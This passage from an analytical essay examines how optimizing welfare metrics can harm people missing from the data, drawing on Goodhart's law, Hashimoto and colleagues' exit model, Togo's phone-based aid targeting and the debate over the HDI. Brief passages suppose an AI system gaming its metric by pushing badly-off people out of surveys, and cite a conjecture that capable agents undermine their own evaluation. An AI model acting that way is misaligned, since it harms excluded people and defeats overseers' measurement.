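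In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend this to errors that are related to the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high goal. For example, if the goal's variance is 4, the error's variance is 1 and the two are unrelated, about 80% of a very high proxy value comes from the goal. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, even though the proxy becomes less informative about differences between the top candidates. In another case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for a high proxy then drives the goal to its minimum.

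In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they want a limit on how strongly developers optimize such systems. The theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions, so their claim about general-purpose AI is an extrapolation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that a past correlation between proxy and goal does not show that maximizing one will maximize the other, but adds that stronger optimization does not always do harm.

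For a mean welfare score, the lower end of the worst-case range limits how far the true mean can fall. With 10% of people missing, a system that raised the measured mean to 10 would leave the true mean at 9 or above, even if all 100 missing people fell to zero. The true mean was 5.7 at the start. So if the missing group is small and stays the same size, optimizing the measured mean cannot ruin the true mean, though it can still ruin the lives of everyone in the group. The true total falls so far in the four-person example partly because half of the people are missing.

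One way to limit optimization is to guard against doing badly on any goal the proxy might plausibly stand for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every possible true goal that has a given correlation with the proxy under some reference policy, such as current practice, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. Its objective rewards a high proxy score but subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty grows as the assumed correlation falls. This could restrain a system that diverts resources, but the method needs the correlation as an input, and nobody can estimate how closely measured welfare tracks a goal that includes the missing people without data on them.

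A flawed proxy can also harm people who are in the data. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund and colleagues analyse a system that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable one that it can visit only rarely. If the proxy gives even slight credit for the intermediate state, the system may stay there permanently, which is the worst possible result. Similarly, a welfare metric that counted enrolment in a job programme as a benefit could lead a system to keep people enrolled instead of helping them find work.

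### How a service loses the people it serves badly

In the models so far, the proxy omits the same things throughout. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a service that creates its own missing group. Developers of a speech recognizer, for instance, regularly retrain it on data from its current users. People with an accent it handles badly tend to give up on it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and may serve them even worse. For each group,

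users next round = users this round × share who stay + newcomers

Loss measures how badly the service performs for a user. As a group's average loss rises, a smaller share of its users stay. In each round, the developers choose the model with the lowest average loss over everyone still using the service, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of users.

In the paper's main example, two groups start with 1,000 users each and gain 1,000 newcomers each per round. The model sorts data points into two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but each group's best line is right only half the time for the other. Each group loses users at a rate equal to the model's error rate for that group. At first the model is about equally accurate for everyone. Then chance leaves one group slightly smaller, the next model fits the other group slightly better,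 and the gap widens. After 500 rounds, there is almost no data from the smaller group.

For example, if 1,000 people from each group join every round and the model is wrong half the time for the losing group, half of that group's users leave each round and its size levels off at 2,000 (1,000 stay and 1,000 arrive). If the model makes almost no mistakes for the other group, hardly anybody leaves and that group grows by nearly 1,000 users a round. After a few hundred rounds, the losing group is under 1% of users, and the average error among current users is below 0.5%. The developers' metric looks excellent, although the service still gives the losing group wrong results half the time.

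This does not happen in every system. A fair state, in which the groups have equal shares and equal losses, can last if small disturbances die out. Hashimoto and colleagues show that disturbances grow when two reactions are together strong enough: the model's response to a small change in the mix of users, and the users' response to a small change in their losses. Rapid turnover stabilizes the system because a large intake of newcomers keeps restoring the original mix.

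Suppose a model predicts a single number for two groups whose true values are −1 and 1. The loss is the squared error, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays each round, and equal numbers of new users from each group replace those who leave. When the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and everyone's loss is 1. If the group at −1 grows to 51% of users, the best prediction moves to −0.02, and the losses become 0.96 for that group and 1.04 for the other. In the next round, the larger group's share is 51.1%, so the imbalance has grown by about a tenth. It keeps growing until the prediction is close to −1.

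Later work on retraining shows when a model and its data stabilize. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarizes earlier proofs that this happens when the model has little influence on the data. It adds that when the influence is strong, even a small stable signal in the data can be enough for stability if the training is suitably adjusted. But a service can also stabilize after losing a group. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' three-group simulations, the only stable states under ordinary training are those in which a single group dominates.

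These proofs usually assume that developers see outcomes for everybody. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that get outcomes only for the people they accept, as when a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It shows that using only accepted people's outcomes can distort retraining and undermine the guarantee that it will settle.

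The model of exit applies best to services that people can leave. Someone who depends on a state benefit may keep using a bad system because they have no alternative. Their complaints would then stay in the data.

### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimization, works without knowing who belongs to which group. Developers minimize average loss for the least favourable reweighting of users, within a limit, instead of for users as they are. This gives extra weight to users with high losses, including members of any group that is doing badly.

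The limit is a radius on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new weights depart from the old ones. If everyone starts with a weight of 1, the divergence is the average of (new weight − 1)². Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the robust loss is at least as high as the loss of any group that makes up a share α of users, if the radius is

r = (1/α − 1)²

Developers who can put a lower bound on the smallest group's share can keep every group's loss low by keeping the robust loss low.

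This radius is larger than necessary for small groups. Moving all the weight to a group means multiplying its members' weights by 1/α and everyone else's by zero. If the groups don't overlap, the divergence is

α × (1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) × (0 − 1)² = 1/α − 1

| Smallest group's share | Hashimoto and colleagues' radius | Radius needed to single out the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 81 | 9 |
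| 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

A wide radius lets the method concentrate on very few people. With a radius of 81, it can put all the weight on 1.2% of users, who may be outliers or people feeding it false data rather than a neglected group of 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist such data. They also consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

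In the two-group example, robust training keeps accuracy for the losing group at about 80%, and at 75% even when the group makes up only 1% of users. With ordinary training, the group's accuracy usually collapses after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested robust training on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They used 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English, in five different mixes. For each mix they trained one system in the ordinary way and one in the robust way, ten in all. They then collected 1,000 sets of responses from online workers, each of whom retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and reported whether they would keep using the system.

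The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell only slightly. If the number of newcomers is constant, a group levels off at newcomers / (1 − retention), so raising retention from 0.70 to 0.85 would double the group's eventual size.

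The experiment supports the idea that better service keeps people, but the researchers used workers' stated intentions to simulate who would stay. They also assigned each worker a dialect to type instead of recruiting people who spoke it. Workers' comments suggest that they valued correct suggestions for slang more than for common words, which the training objective did not take into account.

### Why reweighting cannot reach people with no data

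The robust method can multiply a user's weight by 10 or 100, but it cannot help somebody who has no record, because any multiple of zero is zero. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can control a group's losses when the group has almost no chance of appearing in the data. This restriction is part of the method's definition. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the sets of distributions researchers often use with such divergences contain only those that are "absolutely continuous" with respect to the reference data, which means they give no probability to anything that has none in that data.

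Suppose a system applies the robust approach to the example of 1,000 people. It maximizes the lowest mean that any allowed reweighting of the measured people can produce, and the radius is just large enough for a reweighting to single out the 50 who score 2.6.

| | Before | After policy A | After policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Robust metric | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Mean of the missing | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.87 |

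Policy A, which diverts clinic staff from the shelter, still looks like a gain of 0.2, even though it leaves the people in the shelter worse off than anyone in the data. Policy B, which makes the 50 drop out of the survey, looks like a gain of 3.6 instead of 0.2, because the data no longer include anyone at 2.6 to receive extra weight. As with the poverty indices that favour the poorest, giving priority to the worst-off people in the data makes losing them from the data look more beneficial.

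Hashimoto and colleagues' algorithm would not seek out policy B. It minimizes loss for current users in each round and keeps them by serving them better. The danger comes from a system that can foresee or influence who stays in the data. Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend some of its resources making its own evaluation less effective. Their proof is only partial and depends on assumptions they consider plausible but not undeniable.

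Later methods find the worst-served people more precisely, but they still can't give weight to people who have no record in the data. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) trains a second model that uses people's recorded characteristics and outcomes to find where the first model performs badly, and gives those cases more weight. This improved results for the worst-off groups in several data sets. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) instead weights each person's record by its influence on a fairness objective.

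Wasserstein distance, by contrast, does allow for people unlike anyone in the data. It measures how far the observed values would have to move to turn one distribution into another. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that a limit on this distance, however small, still allows cases that never occurred in the sample. A designer could therefore allow for some people at zero even if the survey found none.

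For a mean score, though, this allowance does not change which policy looks best. If the designer allows an average movement of 0.6 points, the worst-case mean is the measured mean minus 0.6. It is 5.4 before either policy, the same as the lowest possible true mean in the earlier range, and 5.6 after policy A or policy B. Both policies still appear to raise the mean by 0.2, because the designer subtracts the same amount each time. To rank policy A correctly, the system would need to know, or assume, something about how that policy affects the people in the shelter.

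## Evidence from AI systems that allocate help or serve users

In late 2020, the government of Togo began using machine learning to decide who in its poorest rural areas would receive emergency cash. The programme, Novissi, had started that April by paying informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, during the pandemic lockdown. To extend it, the government needed to find the rural poor, but it had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not ask about wealth.

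Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped design the expansion of Togo's Novissi cash aid programme and evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Wealth estimates based on satellite images identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers, matched their answers to records of their calls, texts and mobile payments, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. The model scored every subscriber. The programme had enough money for 29% of those who registered.

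The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed, both in the rural programme and in a simulated nationwide one.

| Method | Missed, rural programme | Missed, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
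| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

A proxy means test estimates a household's consumption from easily checked facts such as its assets and size. It performed best, but it needs data on every household, which Togo did not have. Among the methods the government could have used in the rural areas, phone data found the largest share of poor people, 47%, compared with 33% for paying people in the poorest cantons. The rural figures use a proxy means test to determine who is poor, and the test explains only about half of the variation in consumption.

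### People who could not be paid

All of these percentages describe people with phones. Novissi paid through mobile money, so nobody without access to a phone could be paid, whichever method the government chose. In a national survey from 2018–19, 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none.

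The nationwide simulation used 4,171 of the 6,171 households in that survey, because the other 2,000 had no number that matched the phone companies' records. If those 2,000 were as likely to be poor as the rest, and none of them could be paid, the phone method would have missed about 66% of the poor instead of 50%. They were poorer on average, which would raise that figure. But phone ownership probably rose after the survey, and several people could register through one phone with separate SIM cards, which would lower it.

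The missing households also affect the study's fairness test, which found that the phone method did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. The test compared only heads of households whose phone records the researchers had, so it could not detect the much larger gap in phone ownership between rural men and women.

Aiken and colleagues also calculated total welfare, using a formula that makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. Phone-based targeting produced the highest total in the rural programme. But the rural data came from a survey of phone subscribers, so the calculation gave great weight to the poorest subscribers and excluded people without phones.

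Some people with phones also dropped out. About 40% of eligible voters tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Among survey respondents who had a voter card and managed to register, the algorithm found 61% of the poor, rather than 47%. Evaluating the same algorithm only on successful registrants would therefore have produced a better result.

The Togo case shows how people can be absent from the data, but it is not evidence that money was diverted from them. The alternatives in the table would also have paid people by phone, so the choice of algorithm took nothing away from people without phones.

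### What to assume about a household with no phone

An earlier project in Afghanistan tested the effect of counting households without phones. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) used a government programme for "ultra-poor" households, which village meetings and home visits had already identified. Among 535 households with phone records, a model based on those records found 42% of the ultra-poor, compared with 49% for an index of assets and 45% for a survey of consumption.

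The researchers then added 472 households without phones, weighting the data so that 84% of all households had a phone. When the programme served phoneless households first, the phone-based method ranked a random ultra-poor household as needier than a random other household 68% of the time, close to the 72% for assets and 70% for consumption. When it served them last, the method was only marginally better than choosing at random. The model and phone records were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from where the programme placed households without phones.

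Serving households without phones first worked because lacking a phone was a sign of poverty. In these villages, 72% of ultra-poor households had a phone, compared with 88% of the others. The rule could fail where phone ownership is less closely tied to wealth, or where people learn to hide their phones. It can also make the model redundant. Only about 5.5% of households in this test were eligible, while 16% had no phone, so a budget covering 5.5% of households would all have gone to phoneless households chosen at random.

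Later research has mostly examined when phone data are worth using. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) used records from all the major phone companies in Bangladesh, where a programme was choosing 22,000 of 106,000 listed households for payments of $300. Proxy means tests were again the most accurate method, but they require a visit to every household. At the Afghan study's estimate of $4 a household, testing all 106,000 would cost $424,000, or 6% of the $6.6 million in payments. Testing a million households to find the same number of recipients would cost $4 million. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based targeting would produce the most welfare in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that screen many households to distribute a small budget.

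The evidence on accuracy still comes largely from people with phones. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) compares models from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, and every household in the study had at least one member with a phone number that could be matched to the phone data.

### Satellite maps that overrate the poorest places

Satellite images cover places where few people own phones and where no interviewer has been. However, a model trained to keep its average error small will tend to predict values too close to the average for unusual places. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, show that satellite models overrate the wealth of poor places in Africa and underrate that of rich ones. They describe the pattern as

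predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m, plus random error

where k is below 1. Suppose k is 0.7 and m is 9, on a scale from 0 to 100. A village whose true wealth is 10 will then appear to be at 16, and if the poverty line is 15 it will lose its aid. Changes shrink too, so a programme that raises the village's wealth by 10 points will appear to raise it by 7.

An analyst who has survey data for some places can estimate k and m and reverse the formula, which returns the village's estimate to (16 − 9) / 0.7 = 10. This correction helps when aid depends on a fixed poverty line, but not when an agency pays the hundred poorest villages, because it doesn't change how the villages rank.

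Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, measured how often such errors matter, using data on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their model explained 75% of the variation in household assets, about as much as any published model. With the poverty line set at 20 on a 100-point index, it still misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as being above it.

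The proposed remedy is to have the model give a range for each neighbourhood and classify only those whose whole range lies on one side of the line. When the ranges were adjusted to misclassify at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods and at most 5% of the others, the model could classify 69% of all neighbourhoods, and an agency would survey the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, this approach delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than surveying every neighbourhood or paying everyone.

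The 5% limit is an average, so the error could be higher for a particular group. The limit also depends on having survey data from places like those where the agency will work. It may not hold in a settlement that household surveys don't cover, because that settlement may be unlike any place used to set the ranges.

Combining phone and satellite data can identify poor places that either source alone would miss. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) found that a model using both in Sri Lanka identified 86% of the 25 poorest districts, compared with 69% for satellite data alone and 67% for phone data alone. The results for models that use images may be too high, because the researchers could not confirm that the image software had been trained without the areas used for testing.

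"Poorest" here means lowest on an index of household assets, which is an imperfect proxy for how much people can afford to consume. Only 17 of the 25 districts with the most consumption poverty are also among the 25 with the fewest assets, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss 8. Prediction errors were also about 11% larger in small areas that differ economically from their neighbours, such as a poor village surrounded by richer ones.

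### Health needs that leave no bill

A person can be in the data and still have needs that the data don't show. Hospitals and insurers in the United States have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Its developers trained it to predict medical costs because they reasoned that sicker people cost more.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score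 that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the developer on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In data on 3.7 million insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same original scores. The new version cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

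The original fault was a biased proxy, and changing the proxy largely fixed it. But the new proxy, a count of chronic illnesses, depends on diagnoses, so it helps people whose illnesses doctors have recorded but treated too little. Someone who has never seen a doctor has neither bills nor diagnoses, so neither proxy would reflect their need. Under the old scores, some sicker patients lost places to healthier ones. This resembles diversion, but the study measured who was selected, not how much worse off the others became.

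### Fairness corrections based on people who were let in

Developers often try to correct a biased system by making its error rates equal across groups. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved that if an earlier biased decision determined who is in the data, then under certain conditions the corrected system still treats the same group unfairly.

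Suppose two communities each have 100 families in need. Caseworkers assessed all 100 in the first community but only the 50 with the most obvious need in the second. A new model finds 80 of the 100 families in the first community, and its developers adjust it until it also finds 80% of the assessed families in the second, which is 40 of the 50. It finds only 20 of the 50 unassessed families because they show fewer of the signs it relies on. The error rates among assessed families are equal, but the model finds 80% of all needy families in the first community and 60% in the second.

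Kallus and Zhou applied their analysis to New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police learned whether someone was carrying a weapon only if they stopped them. Adjusting for fairness within those records did not make the system fair to the city's population. Kallus and Zhou also show that reweighting can correct the error rates with suitable data on the whole population. In the example, this would require knowing how many families with less obvious needs live in the second community and having assessed at least a few of them.

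People can also be left out because they don't apply. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) points out that a guarantee of equal admission rates fails if members of a minority don't apply. In Togo, most eligible people did not try to register.

### Platforms that measure how their users feel

Online platforms have tried to optimize something closer to wellbeing. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed two cases from public documents. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", because research had linked active use of social media to greater wellbeing and passive scrolling to less. The company asked a panel of thousands of people which interactions they found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and used the predictions to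 rank posts. YouTube began adding survey-based measures of satisfaction to its recommendation system around 2015.

Facebook changed its video service and accepted a drop in use, which it estimated at about 5% of the time people spent on the site, or 50 million hours a day. Stray found no public evaluation of whether the changes left people better off, and notes that they may have harmed some types of users. An average over the panel would not reveal such harm, and neither company published results for people who had left.

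Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied the trade-off between engagement and welfare. Their method gives every item a predicted score for each and selects it if

(1 − α) × engagement score + α × welfare score ≥ 0

where α is the weight on welfare. They applied this to 39,817 YouTube videos. Starting from the selection with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Further gains were much more expensive, and at a high α another 0.3% of quality cost 5.2% of engagement.

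The result suggests that a platform could improve what it recommends with little loss, but it isn't evidence about anyone's wellbeing. "Welfare" in this analysis is a score based on the predicted chance that a video promotes a conspiracy theory, and the analysis didn't change which videos anyone watched. The paper's separate experiment on choosing which abalone to harvest shows the risk of relying on scarce data. When the researchers trained the welfare model on only 16 examples, giving its predictions any weight made the true welfare score worse.

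AI companies have since begun to ask about wellbeing directly. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which combined an analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence. The trial improves on a platform survey because it measured the same people's wellbeing before and after. However, the survey covered only current ChatGPT users, so it missed people who had quit, perhaps because ChatGPT had served them badly.

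The main gap in the evidence is that very few studies track both a welfare metric that an AI system is optimizing and the lives of the people missing from it. Studies of aid and health record whom an algorithm selects, and studies of platforms record how users respond. Absence from the data and biased proxies are well documented, but none of these studies shows an AI system raising a welfare metric through diversion or exit, and none had a design that would have detected it.

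A standard published by the engineering association IEEE comes closer. It proposes measuring wellbeing among users and non-users before and after a change to an algorithm, then subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change. As of 2020, Stray knew of no published example. The subtraction assumes that the algorithm does not affect non-users. If it raises users' wellbeing by 0.1 points and lowers non-users' wellbeing by 0.1, the comparison will show a benefit of 0.2.

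Counting people who quit as non-users causes a further error. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 900 score 6.1 and 100 score 5.0, and there are 1,000 non-users who score 6.0. A change to the algorithm lowers the 100 to 4.0, and they leave. The mean among current users rises from 5.99 to 6.10, while the mean among non-users, who now include the 100, falls from 6.00 to 5.82. The difference between these two changes looks like a benefit of 0.29 points, although the algorithm change made 100 people worse off and nobody better off. If researchers kept everyone in their original group, they would find the true effect on the original users, an average loss of 0.1 points.

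## The debate over how welfare indicators should be built

Somebody had to choose what to measure and how to combine the results for different people before Facebook could rank posts by how meaningful people found them, or Togo could rank phone subscribers by predicted poverty. Economists and philosophers have argued about such choices for decades, usually assuming that the data cover everyone. Some of their arguments lead to different conclusions when people are missing from the data.

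### How much weight the worst-off should get

A social welfare function combines many people's welfare into one number. The utilitarian version takes the total or the mean, so a one-point gain counts the same whoever receives it. Its defenders see this as equal treatment. They can still favour the poor when dividing money, because an extra $100 usually raises a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's.

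Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare itself matters more if the recipient is badly off. Before averaging, they transform each person's score with a function that flattens out as welfare rises, such as the square root. Raising somebody from 1 to 2 then adds 0.41, while raising somebody from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. Maximin, popularized by the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. Under this rule, that person is never sacrificed to benefit people who are better off, but a large gain for everyone else would be given up to secure a tiny one for that person.

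In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson put these views on a single scale. His method finds the equally distributed equivalent, E, which is the score that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it:

E = (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1 / (1 − ε))

Atkinson index = 1 − E / mean

The analyst chooses ε, the degree of aversion to inequality. If ε is 0, E is the mean. As ε approaches 1, E approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. As ε grows without limit, E approaches the lowest score, which is maximin.

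The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) sets ε to 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index. The ordinary index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The adjusted index first multiplies each component by 1 minus its Atkinson index. This lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437 in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), and UNDP puts the worldwide loss at 22%. Much of the information on inequality comes from household surveys, so the index will understate the loss if those surveys miss the least educated people.

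The table applies three of these rules to the example of 1,000 people, assuming that the 100 missing people all have the same score.

| | Before | After policy A | After policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean | 6.00 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| Measured geometric mean | 5.91 | 6.11 | 6.20 |
| Measured minimum | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| True mean | 5.70 | 5.68 | 5.70 |
| True geometric mean | 5.52 | 5.10 | 5.52 |
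| True minimum | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Policy B, which only makes 50 badly-off people drop out of the survey, raises the measured mean by 3%, the geometric mean by 5% and the minimum by 138%. As with poverty indices that give more weight to the poorest, the false gain grows with the weight on the worst-off. When the data include everyone, the same weighting is an advantage because it makes harm to the worst-off easier to detect. Policy A, which takes clinic staff away from the shelter, lowers the true mean by only 0.4%, but lowers the true geometric mean by 8% and the true minimum by more than half.

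A single score of zero also makes a geometric mean zero. When UNDP measures inequality in schooling, it avoids this by adding one year to everyone's total. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, objects that such substitutions are arbitrary and can determine the result. If policy A had left the people in the shelter at 0 instead of 1, the true geometric mean would be 0. An analyst who replaced their zeros with 0.1 would get 4.05, and one who used 0.01 would get 3.22.

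Governments often weight people by money instead. Cost-benefit analysis commonly adds up what each person would pay for a change, and rich people can pay more. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) discusses a review of criminal-justice research which accepts that such an analysis would favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but a policy can pass this test even if the winners pay nothing.

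Manski would rather base social welfare functions on what a society's members value, including their views about fairness. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that judging outcomes only by people's personal welfare was "very restrictive". Manski replies that people can care about anything, so their preferences can include a concern for justice. This answers part of Sen's objection, but it requires researchers to find out what people prefer. A survey of preferences can miss the same people as a survey of welfare.

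### One number or a dashboard

A life-satisfaction score already sums up how someone's life is going, but a government that measures health, education and income separately has to decide whether to combine them.

The modern debate owes much to a commission that Sen led with the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which reported to the French president in September 2009. Its main finding, according to Trésor-Economics' *Measuring economic performance and social progress* (2009), was that gross domestic product (GDP) cannot be the only indicator of economic performance and social progress. *Two years after the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report*, from the French statistics office INSEE, adds that the commission wanted measures of quality of life, inequality, wellbeing and the environment. To judge sustainability, the commission favoured a dashboard, which is a set of indicators published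 side by side. For quality of life, it asked statistical offices to publish the information others would need to build their own indices.

The best-known composite is the Human Development Index (HDI):

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index (HDI) as an ordinary average of scores for health, schooling and income, so a high income could fully make up for poor health. It switched to multiplying the scores so that a country would need to do reasonably well on all three. Anand mainly objects that an extra year of life now counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one. Benin, for example, has an income score of 0.550. If it had the same health and schooling but the maximum income score of 1, an extra year of life expectancy would raise its HDI by 22% more than it does now.

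Anand also quotes a calculation by Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, about Zimbabwe, which had the lowest HDI in 2010. Its income was barely above the minimum on UNDP's scale, so almost any gain in health would have been multiplied by a number close to zero. To catch up with the next-lowest country through health alone, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years. UNDP has since lowered the minimum income, which makes such an extreme result less likely, but the value the index gives to a year of life still depends on a country's income.

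Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends some complementarity between the dimensions. He argues that balanced development matters for societies and individuals, and that this doesn't undermine the priority due to lives in poor countries. The disagreement is about values, and publishing the formula doesn't settle it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, complains that a defender of the index called it incorrect to calculate the monetary value of a year of life, yet criticized the old version for the trade-offs it assumed. Any index that combines longevity and income implies a rate of exchange between them, even if its publisher doesn't calculate it.

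Ravallion more broadly criticizes what he calls "mashup indices", composites whose producers can set the weights almost freely because theory gives little guidance. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012), he doubts that such indices add much to monitoring the components separately. The argument for combining the components is that separate indicators don't show whether welfare has improved overall when some rise and others fall. A minister choosing between two budgets, or an AI system choosing between two policies, has to weigh health against income somehow, and an explicit index lets others inspect weights that would otherwise be hidden.

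The United Nations recently had the same argument. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. A year later, its report *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them taken from the Sustainable Development Goals. The 31 include life satisfaction, loneliness, homicides, unpaid care work and greenhouse gas emissions. The group also recommended developing a few headline figures but could not agree on any.

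It described two candidate indicators. The first would start with average disposable income, then raise it if a country's inequality was below a fixed reference level and lower it if inequality was above that level. The second would make the same adjustment and also subtract for poor results on health, the environment and perhaps other dimensions. Either indicator could rise if poor people dropped out of the data, both because measured average income would go up and because measured inequality would normally go down.

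The group's report also describes ways to choose weights. Statistical methods derive weights from patterns in the data, which hides the value judgement. Equal weights are easy to explain but arbitrary. Experts or public consultations can set weights openly, though the result depends on who takes part. Researchers can also estimate weights from people's preferences, for instance by measuring how strongly health and income each predict life satisfaction. If homeless people are missing from the survey used for those estimates, the index will omit both their circumstances and their view of what matters.

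Governments remain divided. According to the United Nations (2026), the more than 160 submissions that fed into a paper circulated in September differed on whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. Spain and Malaysia are now leading the talks towards a General Assembly resolution. Several countries, including Bhutan, Canada, Italy, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, had their own dashboards before the expert group reported. The United Kingdom tracks 59 measures of wellbeing, and Mexico has mapped 21 of the group's 31 indicators.

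A dashboard would reveal a policy that raised incomes by damaging health, which a composite might conceal. But if a dashboard shows that 10% of people are poor, 10% are ill and 10% have no clean water, readers can't tell whether these are the same people or three separate groups. UNDP acknowledges that its inequality-adjusted index has the same limitation, because its data on health, schooling and income come from different sources. To capture such overlaps, the expert group's dashboard includes a multidimensional poverty index, which requires a survey that collects data on every indicator from the same person.

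### Averages and breakdowns by group

When governments adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, they pledged to "leave no one behind". One target calls for data broken down by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and location. A breakdown can show that a group's welfare is falling while the average rises, and the group can use that evidence to demand better treatment.

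The data behind welfare indicators are often thin. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP puts an indicator in its top tier if its methods are established and countries regularly produce data covering at least half of the countries and half of the population in each relevant region. An indicator could qualify with no data on nearly half of a region's people. Life satisfaction is in the second tier because many countries don't regularly survey it. Several of the group's indicators are two to four years out of date. The World Bank's *Filling the gaps in survey data for a world free of poverty* reports that recent poverty estimates for sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa rely largely on surveys from before the Covid-19 pandemic.

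Even a recent survey may not support the breakdown people want. Most poverty surveys record what a household consumes, not what each member gets. An analyst who uses them to compare men and women has to assume that households share equally, which is often what is in question.

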